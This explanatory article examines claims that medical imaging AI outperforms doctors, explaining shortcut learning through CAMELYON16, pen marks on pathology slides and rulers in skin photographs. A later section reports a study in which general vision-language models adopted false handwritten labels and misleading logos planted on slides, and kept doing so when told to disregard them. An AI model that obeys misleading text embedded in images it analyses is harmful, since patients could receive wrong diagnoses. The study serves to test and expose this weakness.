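# Claims that AI outperforms doctors at diagnosis, and shortcut learning in medical images

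## How AI is compared with doctors, and what a shortcut is

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems for medical images take in a picture of the body, such as a chest X-ray, a photograph of a mole or a scan of a tissue slide, and return a diagnosis or a probability of disease. *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (Kooi, 2022) traces the idea to 1966 and the present wave of interest to 2012, when neural networks became much better at recognizing images. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which developers fit to examples. Researchers commonly test a medical network by comparing its answers with those of doctors on the same images, none of which were used to train the network. The networks have quite often matched or outperformed the doctors.

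Such a result can be genuine but misleading, because a model can beat doctors on a test set without having learned to see the disease. Medical images also contain things unrelated to the disease itself, such as the look of a particular scanner, a tube from a treatment already under way, or sometimes a pathologist's pen mark. If one of these is correlated with the diagnosis in the data, a model can score well by detecting it. *Beyond Classification* (2026) lists scanner artefacts, image borders and background textures among the cues that let medical models do well on familiar data without learning the evidence of disease. Test scores may not reveal this problem. In *Mask of Truth*, researchers covered parts of medical images and measured how well networks still performed. The scores gave strong evidence that the networks relied on irrelevant regions of chest X-rays, but showed no sign of this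 for eye photographs used to detect glaucoma. The researchers concluded that the problem can stay hidden in the eye photographs.

### How a model learns from labelled images

Developers start with a training set, a large collection of images that each have a label such as "cancer" or "no cancer". For each image, the network outputs a number *p* between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability of cancer. A formula called the loss then compares the estimate with the label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log *p* for an image labelled "cancer" and −log(1 − *p*) for one labelled "no cancer". A cancer image therefore adds 0.11 to the total loss if *p* = 0.9, and 2.30 if *p* = 0.1. An optimisation procedure works out which small change to each of the network's adjustable values would lower the total, makes those changes, and repeats this many thousands of times. Developers keep back a second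 set of labelled images (the validation set) to check progress and choose between versions, and a third (the test set) for the final score.

The loss depends only on the label and *p*, not on why *p* was high. Anything in the image that helps to tell the two piles apart lowers the loss, whether it is a tumour or something else.

Kooi, who works at the medical AI company Lunit, gives the example of a training set in which the diseased cases come from one make of scanner and the healthy cases from another, and one make produces brighter images. Average brightness is far easier to compute than the signs of a disease, and a network could classify the whole training set perfectly using brightness alone. On a new set in which each make supplied half of the diseased cases and half of the healthy ones, the network would be right 50% of the time.

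*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* describes a network that Hill and colleagues trained to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid eating refried beans. The network was moderately accurate, although eating beans leaves no known mark on the knee. Presumably it learned to use something else in the images that correlates with diet, perhaps signs of the kind of patient or the clinic.

Training also tends to make networks rely on easy cues. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out that standard optimisation methods favour simple functions, and that a network trained with cross-entropy tends to stop learning once a simple predictor suffices. They argue that collecting far more data rarely helps, because large real-world datasets also contain systematic coincidences.

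A whole-slide image, a digital scan of stained tissue on a glass slide, is too large for most networks to process at once, so developers cut it into thousands of small square tiles. If pathologists have outlined the tumour, each tile can have its own label. But outlining takes time and expertise, and many datasets have only a slide-level label, one diagnosis for the whole slide that doesn't show where the cancer is. *Towards a Comprehensive Benchmark for Pathological Lymph Node Metastasis in Breast Cancer* (Ling, Lei and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual rule for training on these labels: a slide counts as cancerous if at least one of its tiles does. Under that rule, a network can lower its loss by using any tiles that reliably distinguish cancer slides from the others, even if those tiles contain no cancer.

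### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

To score a model or a doctor, researchers must first establish which patients have the disease. The evidence they accept as the true diagnosis, such as a biopsy or later follow-up, is called the reference standard. Each yes-or-no answer then falls into one of four categories, depending on whether it says the disease is present and whether the reference standard agrees. The counts below, calculated from published percentages, are for one experienced pathologist who looked for breast cancer in 129 lymph node slides.

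| | Cancer present | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologist flagged the slide | 46 | 1 |
| Pathologist cleared the slide | 3 | 79 |
| Total | 49 | 80 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, here 46 of 49, or 94%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, here 79 of 80, or 99%.

Neither number means much alone, since a program that flagged every slide would have a sensitivity of 100%. *The role of artificial intelligence-based foundation models and “copilots” in cancer pathology* describes a less extreme example. Challa and colleagues tested a program for detecting cancer in lymph nodes that had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 41.5%, so it missed no cancer but raised an alarm on more than half of the healthy cases. Only 29.5% of its alarms were correct. The program would be unsuitable for making the diagnosis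 itself, but it may still be a useful aid, because pathologists could easily recognise the false alarms and could trust the all-clears.

Most models give a graded score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at each threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With 49 cancer slides and 80 healthy ones, there are 49 × 80 = 3,920 pairs, and an AUC of 0.994 means that about 24 of them are in the wrong order. Because the AUC measures only ranking, a hospital that bought the model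 would still have to choose a threshold and accept the resulting false alarms.

### CAMELYON16: 32 algorithms and 12 pathologists

Those 129 slides come from CAMELYON16, a contest that ran from November 2015 to November 2016 and included a reader study, in which doctors and a model judge the same cases. The task was to find breast cancer that had spread to the sentinel lymph nodes, the first nodes to receive fluid draining from the tumour. Doctors choose treatment partly based on whether the cancer has spread there. The search is tedious because a deposit may be less than 2 mm across (a micrometastasis) in a wide field of normal tissue. Deposits of 2 mm or more (macrometastases) are much easier to see.

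The organisers gathered 399 slides, one per patient, from hospitals in Nijmegen and Utrecht in the Netherlands. They outlined the tumour deposits under the supervision of expert pathologists. For every slide that was difficult or looked clean, they also used a second, antibody-based stain (immunohistochemistry) that makes tumour cells stand out. The reference standard was therefore better than anyone's reading of the ordinary stain. Contestants received 270 slides with outlines for training, and the organisers kept the other 129 for the test. In total, 23 teams submitted 32 algorithms.

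Eleven pathologists judged the same 129 slides under a microscope, in a session that imitated routine work and had a flexible two-hour limit. Half of them took 120 minutes or more, or roughly a minute per slide. Another pathologist worked on a screen with no time limit, marked every deposit, and took about 30 hours, or 14 minutes per slide.

The best algorithm, from a team at Harvard Medical School and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had an AUC of 0.994 (95% confidence interval 0.983 to 0.999). The panel of eleven pathologists averaged 0.810, and its best member reached 0.884. The pathologist who worked without a time limit reached 0.966 (0.927 to 0.998). Only seven of the 32 algorithms beat the panel by a statistically significant margin, and the weakest, at 0.556, did barely better than chance.

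The panel scored lower because it missed cancers. Its mean specificity was 98.5%, but its mean sensitivity was 62.8%, with about 93% for slides with macrometastases and 38% for slides with micrometastases only. A reader who answers only yes or no has an AUC equal to the average of sensitivity and specificity. For the panel that average is 0.807, so its AUC of 0.810 adds little to the two figures. Each panel member's actual combination of sensitivity and false alarms also lay below the best algorithm's curve, so the algorithm found more of the cancers at the same rate of false alarms. This suggests that the panel's five-step rating scale, which is coarser than the software's scores, was not the main reason for its lower AUC.

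So the best algorithm was better than the panel and level with the unhurried pathologist. Both statements are true, and they license different conclusions.

The first supports the claim that software can find more small deposits than pathologists working at a minute per slide, given one slide per patient with one ordinary stain, in a collection where the organisers had deliberately included many cancers. It does not show that software diagnoses better than a pathology department, because Dutch guidelines call for the antibody stain whenever the ordinary slides look clean, and the panel could not order it. *Clinical implementation of artificial-intelligence-assisted detection of breast cancer metastases* (van Dooijeweert, Flach and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Utrecht in which expert pathologists without software found 12 of 13 macrometastases on the ordinary slides but only 7 of 14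 micrometastases. The antibody stain then revealed the rest. The time limit therefore does not fully explain why the panel did poorly on small deposits, but deposits missed on the ordinary slides can still be found with the antibody stain before a diagnosis is made.

The Utrecht pathologists found 8 of 10 micrometastases at first look when using the software. Those numbers are too small to prove much, and the trial, which covered 190 specimens, was not randomised. Its main finding was that pathologists with the software were about a third less likely to need the antibody stain to find a metastasis, after adjustment for the size of the deposits.

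The second statement, that the algorithm was level with the unhurried pathologist, is in some ways more impressive, because 14 minutes per slide is about as much attention as anyone will ever give this stain. On the separate task of locating individual deposits, that pathologist found 72.4% of them with no false alarms, and the best algorithm found about the same share with one false alarm in 80 healthy slides. But this comparison involves one person and 129 slides, and the confidence intervals overlap, so the sample is too small to distinguish a tie from a modest lead for either side. The contest also tested only for breast cancer deposits, while a pathologist who looks at a lymph node may also notice a lymphoma or an infection.

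Even this careful dataset has errors in its reference standard. Ling and colleagues had pathologists re-examine the CAMELYON slides, correct wrong labels and remove slides with blur, poor staining, doubtful tumour or the after-effects of treatment. They kept 386 of the 399. Eight of those contained only isolated tumour cells, a category the organisers had meant to leave out. Label errors matter most at the top of the ranking, where scores are close to perfect. Each cancer slide is in 80 of the 3,920 pairs, so a single wrong label could shift an AUC by as much as 0.02, over three times the gap between the winner and a perfect score. Ling and colleagues also found that cleaning the data from CAMELYON17, a follow-up contest, changed the order of the models somewhat, but the same model stayed first.

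### The same hospitals, and other hospitals

The CAMELYON16 organisers divided their slides at random, so the training and test slides came from the same two hospitals and the same two scanners. This was an internal test, which uses held-out cases from the same sources as the training data. External validation tests the unchanged model on patients from places or periods not used to develop it.

Jarkman, Karlberg and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization of Deep Learning in Digital Pathology*, externally validated a later model for this task. A group in Nijmegen had trained the model on CAMELYON slides from five centres, and Jarkman and colleagues tested it on slides from a hospital in Linköping, Sweden. Its AUC was 0.969 on the CAMELYON16 test slides and 0.929 on Swedish sentinel nodes, though the interval for the Swedish result was wide (0.800 to 0.998) and the fall could be chance. A second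 score, which averages the share of deposits found at six fixed false-alarm rates, fell from 0.838 to 0.744. It fell further, to 0.503, on nodes from a different operation, in which the surgeon removes as many nodes from the armpit as possible. That interval was even wider (0.201 to 0.911), but every score was lower on the Swedish slides. When Jarkman and colleagues retrained the model with local slides added, the score on the armpit nodes rose by about half. Externally validating the retrained model would require slides from another hospital.

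The mix of cases can change a model's score even if the model performs the same on each kind of case. Kooi imagines a model that finds 100% of the disease on scanners from manufacturer A and 50% on scanners from manufacturer B. If A supplies 90% of the test cases, the reported sensitivity is 95%. At a hospital with the proportions reversed, it would be 55%. Test sets also differ from the clinic because researchers choose what goes into them. *AI for pathologists* describes a recent test of a commercial lymph-node detector on a set of 172 slides. The researchers had excluded slides with artefacts, dead tissue, poor staining or an equivocal diagnosis, which a working pathologist has to read.

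A model's accuracy may drop at a new hospital because stains and scanners vary, and tumour cells may be harder to recognise in unfamiliar colours. A worse possibility is that the model never relied on the tumour cells, but the drop alone does not prove this.

### What counts as a shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the available data but is not the disease itself, so relying on it fails when it is absent or indicates something else. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it fell to random guessing, because it had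 learned where the shapes were and nothing useful about what they looked like.

At least three rules would have solved the original problem: go by the shape, go by the position, or count the white pixels (the moons were smaller). A test can distinguish these rules only if its pictures break the link between position and shape. Adding more pictures with the same arrangement does not help.

A shortcut is different from overfitting, the more familiar failure in machine learning. An overfitted network has learned peculiarities of its training images, so it does well on those but badly on an internal test, which uses held-out images from the same source. A network that relies on a shortcut passes the internal test, because the held-out images contain the same cue. Internal testing is the standard safeguard against overfitting, but it doesn't protect against shortcuts and may give false comfort.

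People naturally assume that anyone who gets the right answers got them in the expected way. Geirhos and colleagues recount a story from the early 1990s about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and their apparent ability to tell the colours apart disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour. For machine learning, Geirhos and colleagues propose a rule adapted from animal psychology, that researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain the result well enough.

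A confounder is something linked to both the diagnosis and the look of the image, such as the hospital or a treatment already given. It is present in how the data arose, whether or not a model exploits it. Kooi gives an example in which one site has only Siemens scanners and another has only Philips scanners. Smoking is more common near the first site, so a smoking-related type of lung nodule is more common there too. The site is the confounder. If a model does worse at the first site, that result alone doesn't show whether the scanner or the type of nodule is the cause. If a model learned during training to treat the look of a Siemens scan as evidence of that type of nodule, the look would be a shortcut, and it would work because of the confounder. Treatment can also be a confounder. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*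 (2025) describes how a device used to treat a disease becomes correlated with the label, so that a network can learn the device as a sign of the disease.

Researchers do not always distinguish shortcuts from confounders. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) notes that the literature uses "shortcuts", "spurious correlations", "confounders" and "Clever Hans behavior" (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner) for the same phenomenon. The distinction is still useful in practice, because a team can look for confounders before training a model, by asking where the diseased and healthy images came from, but has to test a model to find a shortcut.

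A shortcut is hardest to distinguish from a legitimate clue that doctors don't use. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* notes that networks can predict a person's age, sex, smoking status and systolic blood pressure from a photograph of the retina. If a network detects the damage that years of high blood pressure do to small blood vessels, it has found a real sign of risk, and the software would be useful partly because doctors overlook that sign. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the aim in medicine may be to improve on human judgement, and that departing from the human method is therefore not in itself a fault.

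Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on whether its link to the disease would hold elsewhere. *SHORTKIT-ML* defines shortcuts as signals that have no causal bearing on the task, predict well in the training data, and become unstable when the data change. High blood pressure damages vessels wherever a patient is treated, but the brightness of a scan is associated with disease only while the same machine serves the same group of patients. Age falls in between, because many cancers are more common in older people almost everywhere. A model that picked up age from an image and raised its estimate accordingly would be using a real and fairly stable association. But it would not have detected the tumour itself, and it would tend to do worst on young patients who had one.

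## Pen marks on cancer slides

A story about medical AI goes roughly as follows. Developers trained a program to find cancer on scanned tissue slides, and it seemed to do better than doctors. Then somebody noticed that many of the cancer slides had pen marks left by the pathologists who had made the diagnoses, and the program had learned to detect those marks.

Searches of the web and the medical and computing literature found no published study that matches the whole story. It may have started in a talk, an interview or a book, which such searches cover poorly, or it may be a garbled version of a different case. *Explainability and causability in digital pathology*, a review of AI for tissue slides, takes its example of a visible confounder from photographs of skin, where a melanoma detector's answers were associated with the ink that surgeons draw on patients. Someone retelling that case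 could easily have changed ink on skin to ink on slides, though this is a guess. Until somebody finds the original, the story is only safe to use as an illustration.

There is better evidence for its parts. Pathologists do write on slides, and they have more reason to do so when they find cancer. A patent filing reports a prostate cancer model that scored 92% while focusing on ink, although the inventors did not compare it with doctors. *Augmenting the Pathology Lab* (Ianni, Soans and colleagues, 2019) criticised a prominent study for leaving out slides with pen marks, and cited earlier work in which ink had affected the predictions of neural networks.

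### Why pathologists write on the glass

*Overcoming an annotation hurdle* (Schüffler, Yarlagadda and colleagues, 2021) describes how pathologists routinely outline the cancerous part of the tissue in pen to show the laboratory which area to use for molecular testing. Other marks record the tumour's stage or the number of lymph nodes with cancer in them, or point something out to a student.

*Tissue Cross-Section and Pen Marking Segmentation in Whole Slide Images* (2024) contrasts pen marks with air bubbles and dust. Bubbles and dust land in random places, so they make a model's task harder without providing any clues. Most pen marks, however, are close to the tissue that matters for the diagnosis.

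Machine-learning researchers call this kind of cue a leak, meaning information about the answer that gets into the test data but won't be available when people use the system. The ink is there because a pathologist has already examined the slide and found something, so a program that reads slides before the pathologist does won't have it to rely on. The ink would still be there if the program were double-checking old diagnoses, but its agreement with the pathologist would be worthless, since it would be copying the diagnosis it was supposed to check.

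In some slide collections, the ink matches the diagnosis almost perfectly. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, a 2025 protocol for a system that reads prostate biopsies, draws most of its slides from a Swedish screening trial with a consistent marking procedure. The developers discard any slide from that trial whose marks conflict with the diagnosis, such as a marked slide recorded as benign. A model could diagnose all the remaining slides correctly from the ink alone if it received them as they came from the pathologist, so the developers take several steps to keep the ink from reaching the model.

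Clusmann, Schulz and colleagues, in *A pen mark is all you need* (preprint, December 2024), looked for pen marks on 3,795 slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public archive that many developers use for training. On average 11.6% of the slides had marks, ranging from 0.9% for ovarian cancer to 32.8% for prostate cancer. Maleki, Afshari and colleagues, in *Ink Marker Segmentation in Histopathology Images Using Deep Learning* (2020), had earlier put the figure for the archive at about 12%.

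Pen marks may be more common on hospital slides than on those in the archive, because people could have erased marks or cropped slides before uploading them. Clusmann and colleagues asked five German pathology institutes to each check at least 100 randomly chosen cases from the past five years. On average, 18.1% of the slides had marks, and 30.1% of the cases included at least one marked slide. About two thirds of the marked slides had readable text, and 45% had a marked region of tissue.

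How much the ink reveals about a diagnosis depends on how often it appears on cancer slides compared with benign ones, which these percentages don't show. TCGA consists mostly of tumours, so ink would do little there to help a model separate cancer from healthy tissue, but it could still reveal the organ. In a set with equal numbers of prostate and ovarian cancer slides, a marked slide would be about 36 times as likely to be prostate as ovarian.

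### How one inked tile can settle the answer

Ink is most dangerous when developers train on slide-level labels, which don't show where the cancer is. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Researchers Report Milestone in Use of Artificial Intelligence in Pathology* describes a system that Gabriele Campanella and colleagues at the New York cancer centre trained this way to detect cancer. Their study is the one that Ianni and colleagues criticised for leaving out marked slides.

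Many such systems use a technique called attention. A network converts each tile, often 128 pixels on a side, into a feature vector, which is a list of numbers that summarises what the tile looks like. An attention layer then computes a weight for each tile. The program multiplies each feature vector by its tile's weight and adds the results to get a single vector for the whole slide. The last layers of the network turn that vector into a probability of cancer.

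Training adjusts the attention layer along with the rest of the network, so the tiles that best predict the label get the highest weights without anyone specifying which tiles matter.

In a widely used version, the attention layer gives tile *k* a score *s*ₖ, and the tile's weight is exp(*s*ₖ) divided by the sum of exp(*s*) over all tiles, so the weights add up to 1. Suppose a slide has 5,000 tiles, and one with ink on it scores 12 while the other 4,999 score 0. Since exp(12) is about 162,755 and exp(0) is 1, the inked tile has a weight of 162,755 / (162,755 + 4,999), or about 0.97. The vector for the whole slide then describes the inked tile almost entirely.

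The technique is meant to give some tiles more weight than others. A small deposit of cancer may fill only one or two of the 5,000 tiles, and a network that weighted them all equally would miss it among the normal tissue. But unequal weighting also means that a single tile with ink on it can determine the result.

Ink is also easier to learn than cancer. Tumour cells vary between patients and can resemble normal cells, whereas a stroke of blue marker looks much the same on every slide and unlike any stained tissue. Once the network has learned the ink, it learns little more from the marked slides, even though they contain tumours too. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the strength of the correction from a cancer slide is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the network's estimated probability of cancer. If ink has already raised *p* to 0.99, the correction is one-fiftieth as strong as it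 would be for a slide on which the network is undecided (*p* = 0.5).

Outlining tumours for training would reduce the problem by making ink a much poorer predictor of the label. Pathologists often draw their pen line around a tumour instead of over it, so many inked tiles would fall outside the outline and be labelled "normal".

### The prostate model in the patent filing

The closest documented match to the story is *Critical Component Detection Using Deep Learning and Attention* (2022), a patent filing that dates back to a US application from September 2020. The inventors warn that models trained on marked slides can wrongly learn to treat ink as evidence of malignancy. They propose training a second network to find the ink and deleting the inked tiles before training the cancer detector.

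The ink detector also learns from slide-level labels, in this case "ink" and "no ink". The inventors trained and tested it on 240 skin slides and 465 prostate slides, half of them with ink. They chose almost only malignant tissue. In a mixed collection, the ink detector might have learned to recognise cancer instead of ink, just as a cancer detector can learn to recognise ink, and the error would have been equally hard to notice.

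To find the inked tiles on a slide, the program sorts all the tiles by attention weight and runs the ink detector on the lower half. If the detector finds no ink, the program treats those tiles as clean and searches the upper half. If it finds ink, the program treats the whole upper half as inked and searches the lower half. It keeps halving until it finds the cutoff, which takes 12 rounds for a slide with 4,096 tiles. The program then removes every tile above the cutoff, and the rest are available for training.

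The ink detector reached a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 98% on 106 slides that the inventors had held back for testing. They then trained two versions of a prostate cancer detector. The version trained with the ink reached 92%. According to the inventors, it did so by wrongly focusing on inked tiles. The version trained without the ink reached 95%, with fewer false alarms.

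This supports one part of the story, that a model can score well while relying on ink. A developer who saw only the 92% would have had little reason to suspect a problem. But in the story the ink makes the model look better than it is, and here the model with ink did worse than the one without. The filing includes no test of the first model on clean slides, which would be needed to measure how much of the 92% came from ink. The inventors also don't report how many slides they used to compare the two versions, so the three-point difference could be chance. They were trying to patent the remedy, so they had an interest in showing that it worked.

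### What ink does to a test score

An invented example shows how ink could produce the result in the story. Suppose a test set has 500 cancer slides and 500 benign ones, with ink on 60% of the cancer slides and 5% of the benign ones. A program that called every inked slide cancer would flag 300 of the cancer slides and clear 475 of the benign ones. It would have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95% without using any information about the tissue.

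Now suppose a model has also learned something about tissue, which alone would give it a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. The model flags a slide if either the ink or the tissue indicates cancer. If the two cues are independent within each group of slides, the model misses a cancer only when both cues miss it, which happens in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of cancers, so its sensitivity is 88%. It clears a benign slide only when both cues are negative, so its specificity is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%.

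| Cue and slides | Cancers flagged, of 500 | Benign slides cleared, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Ink alone, test set | 300 (60%) | 475 (95%) |
| Ink or tissue, test set | 440 (88%) | about 428 (85.5%) |
| Ink or tissue, clean slides | 350 (70%) | 450 (90%) |
| Ink or tissue, hospital that marks 30% of all slides regardless of diagnosis | 395 (79%) | 315 (63%) |

Imagine a pathologist who ignores the ink, finds 80% of the cancers and clears 86% of the benign slides. On the test set, the model finds 40 more cancers than the pathologist at almost the same specificity, so its developers could truthfully report that it had beaten a doctor. On clean slides, it misses 150 cancers, compared with the pathologist's 100. The last row of the table covers a hospital where pathologists mark slides for all sorts of reasons. There, the model would wrongly flag 185 of 500 benign slides as cancer.

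Because the slides in an internal test have the same marks, the test would reveal this only if the results were split into marked and unmarked slides. In the test set, the model flags all 300 marked cancers but only 140 of the 200 unmarked ones, and it also flags all 25 marked benign slides.

The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If pathologists mostly mark large, obvious tumours, the ink will be on cancers that the tissue model would have found anyway. At the extreme, sensitivity stays at 70% and the ink only causes false alarms on marked benign slides. At the other extreme, ink marks every cancer that the tissue model misses, and sensitivity on the test set is 100%. The prostate model in the patent filing may have been nearer to the first extreme, which would explain why removing the ink raised its score.

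The example also assumes that the model learned as much about tissue as it would have without ink. But marked slides contribute little to training once a network has learned to recognize the ink, so the model's sensitivity on clean slides could well be below 70%.

### Getting rid of the ink

The simplest remedy is to leave out marked slides, as Campanella and colleagues did. *Yet Another Automated Gleason Grading System (YAAGGS) by weakly supervised deep learning*, a study of software that grades prostate cancer, also excluded slides with indelible markings. This removes the leak but changes the mix of cases. In the example above, it would leave 200 cancer slides and 475 benign ones, so the share of cancer would fall from 50% to 30%. The remaining cancers would be those that no pathologist had marked, which may not be typical.

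Ianni and colleagues, by contrast, tested a system for sorting skin slides on 13,537 images from three laboratories without excluding any, even those with pen marks, air bubbles, blur or no tissue. The system put 78% of the cases into the right one of four groups. When it answered only the 20% of cases where it was most confident, it was right 98% of the time. This is a fairer test of how software copes with ordinary slides, but the overall accuracy doesn't show whether the ink helped or hurt the system's performance.

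Developers who want to keep the slides but delete the ink first have to locate the ink. Maleki and colleagues explain that a simple rule about colour fails because pathologists use pens of many colours, including reds and pinks close to those of the stained tissue, and because the ink may be faint or may cross the tissue and change its colour. They trained networks to outline the ink on 4,305 image patches. The best network had an F1 score of 94.5%, compared with 73.1% for an existing program. (The F1 score combines the share of the ink that a program finds with the share of what it marks that is ink.) However, they divided the patches at random, so patches from the same slide could be in both the training and test sets. The network might do less well on slides from a new hospital.

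Even perfectly removing the ink from a scan may leave nearby tissue blurred, because scanners focus on points on the slide and a pen mark can make them focus at the wrong depth. The Swedish-led team that developed the prostate system points out that a model could then learn to associate blur with cancer. The team covers everything outside the tissue so that marks beside it never reach the model. Where ink lies on the tissue or has spoiled the focus, they wash the glass and scan it again if they can, and otherwise exclude the slide. Most people who train models on a public archive can't wash the slides because they have only the scans.

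Software by Schüffler and colleagues turns a pathologist's pen marks into training labels. It traces the pen line, fills in the enclosed area and saves that area as an outline of the cancer. On 319 marked slides, its outlines closely matched those that people had drawn on a computer (an overlap score of 0.942, where 1 is perfect), and it took 15 minutes instead of five hours. Developers would still have to hide the pen line itself from the model, or the line would remain a clue to which tiles contain cancer.

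### Labels that a model can read

A vision-language model is a general AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. It can read text in images, so a note on a slide could affect its answer even if it was never trained on marked slides. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Clusmann and colleagues tested this with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

The researchers used 42 slides for three tasks. On 14 slides of bowel cancer, the models had to choose the T-stage, which describes how far the tumour has grown, from five options. On 13 slides of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients, they had to count all the nodes and those that contained cancer. On 15 slides of thyroid cancer, they had to determine whether the tumour had a mutation in the BRAF gene, in a RAS gene, or in neither. The researchers made three versions of each slide: one with no label, one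 with the right answer in computer-generated handwriting on an empty part of the image, and one with a wrong answer in the same handwriting. They ran each model on every version three times.

| Model | T-stage, no label | Lymph nodes, no label | Mutation, no label | All tasks, true label | All tasks, false label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 38% | 31% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 36% | 93% | 100% | 0% |
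| GPT-4o | 68% | 23% | 38% | 84% | 0% |

With a false label, none of the models gave any right answers. The sample is small, but the effect is too large to be chance. If a model's true accuracy with false labels were 10%, it would have about a 1% chance of getting all 42 slides wrong.

Without labels, some of the models scored about what they could have by guessing. Nine of the 15 thyroid tumours had the BRAF mutation, so a model that always answered "BRAF" would have scored 60%, the same as Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o's 38% is close to the 33% expected from guessing among three options. Of the mutation results, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 93% suggests skill, and a false label reduced that score to zero as well.

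The models may not have been wrong to use the labels. Clusmann and colleagues acknowledge that a handwritten stage on a slide usually comes from a pathologist and is usually correct. They therefore tried a weaker hint. They designed logos for two invented institutions, a "National Ovarian Cancer Center" and a "National Prostate Cancer Center", and put one or the other in the corner of each of 30 slides, half showing ovarian cancer and half prostate cancer. The models had to choose the organ from five options.

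Without a logo, Claude 3 Opus was right 30% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 43% and GPT-4o 18%. With the logo that matched the cancer, the figures rose to 90%, 90% and 100%. With the other logo, they fell to 9%, 7% and 0%. A person who couldn't read the tissue might reasonably use a logo as some evidence of where a slide came from. But Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had each recognised 58% of the prostate cancers without a logo, so the wrong logo must have overridden some answers that the tissue supported.

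The researchers had also asked the models to flag a slide if anything on it looked suspicious or contradictory. False labels produced no clear increase in flags in the T-stage and lymph node tasks. The models flagged falsely labelled slides significantly more often than unlabelled ones only in the mutation task.

Clusmann and colleagues then repeated the whole experiment with an extra instruction to concentrate on the tissue and disregard labels and watermarks because these could be misleading. The repeat doubled the number of answers from 1,944 to 3,888, but the instruction made very little difference. Across all tasks with false labels or logos, accuracy went from 4.2% to 4.7% for Claude 3 Opus and from 2.8% to 6.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and stayed at 0% for GPT-4o. None of these changes was statistically significant. With true labels, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 91% to 100%, although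 a model that had stopped using the labels should have done worse.

Each slide appeared with and without a label, so the label must have caused the change in the answers. This paired-image test provides much stronger evidence than an attention map that happens to highlight ink. But the experiment concerns a different failure from the one in the story. A cancer detector that has learned to associate pen marks with cancer from its training data would react even to a meaningless squiggle. The vision-language models could read the labels and repeated them, whether they were right or wrong. Deleting ink from the training slides might fix the detector, but it would not stop a model that can read from relying on a label it receives later. Clusmann and colleagues suggest hiding the labels before the image reaches the model, which would solve that problem.

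The result may not apply to specialised software either. The team tested only general commercial models without special training on tissue slides, according to EKFZ for Digital Health's *Potential weakness of popular AI models* (2025), a news release from the Dresden research centre that co-led the study. The researchers presume that models trained for pathology would be less easily misled, but they did not test this. They used the three models in October and November 2024, and the makers have since released several newer generations, so the percentages should not be applied to current models. A new test would be fairly easy to run, since the images, prompts and code are public.

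## Ink and rulers in photographs of moles

Evidence that ink can mislead a diagnostic model is much stronger for skin photographs than for tissue slides. Published studies of skin photographs include comparisons in which a network matched or beat dermatologists and experiments in which ink beside a mole changed a network's diagnosis.

Attempts to diagnose skin lesions by computer go back more than 30 years, but their accuracy was limited, according to the review *What is AI?*. In 2017, *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues) described a network trained at Stanford University on 129,450 images of 2,032 diseases. The researchers compared it with 21 board-certified dermatologists on images of lesions, using biopsy results as the reference standard. The tasks were to tell keratinocyte carcinomas, the most common skin cancers,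 from harmless growths called seborrheic keratoses, and to tell melanoma, the deadliest, from benign moles. The researchers also tested melanoma diagnosis on dermoscopic images, which are taken through a lit magnifier held close to the skin. The network's AUC was at least 0.91 in all three tests, according to Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor*.

The dermatologists had to choose between biopsying or treating the lesion and reassuring the patient. Each dermatologist's answers gave a single point, a combination of sensitivity and specificity, and Esteva, Kuprel and Novoa note on their project page that most of these points lay below the network's curve. The published claim was more modest: the network performed on par with the experts. Even this result depends a little on the question asked, because a careful doctor will biopsy some lesions that are probably harmless, and each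 of those counts as a false alarm. The researchers also asked the dermatologists whether each lesion looked malignant or benign, although they thought this a less natural question.

The following year, Holger Haenssle and colleagues, a German-led group, made a stronger claim. They trained a network on more than 100,000 dermoscopic images and compared it with 58 dermatologists. According to *Machine Learning and Its Application in Skin Cancer*, the dermatologists averaged 86.6% sensitivity and 71.3% specificity when they saw only the dermoscopic images. With clinical information and ordinary photographs as well, they averaged 88.9% and 75.7%, though only the rise in specificity was statistically significant. The network had significantly higher specificity than the dermatologists in both rounds and outperformed most of them, so its lead did not depend entirely on withholding information that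 a doctor would normally have.

### The ruler in the Stanford images

Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist who worked on the Stanford network, told The Daily Beast in 2017 that the network had become more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture. Dermatologists tend to measure a lesion only if it worries them, so images with a ruler were more likely to show cancer. Novoa repeated this to Dermatology Times and called it "just a small example" of the biases that data can introduce.

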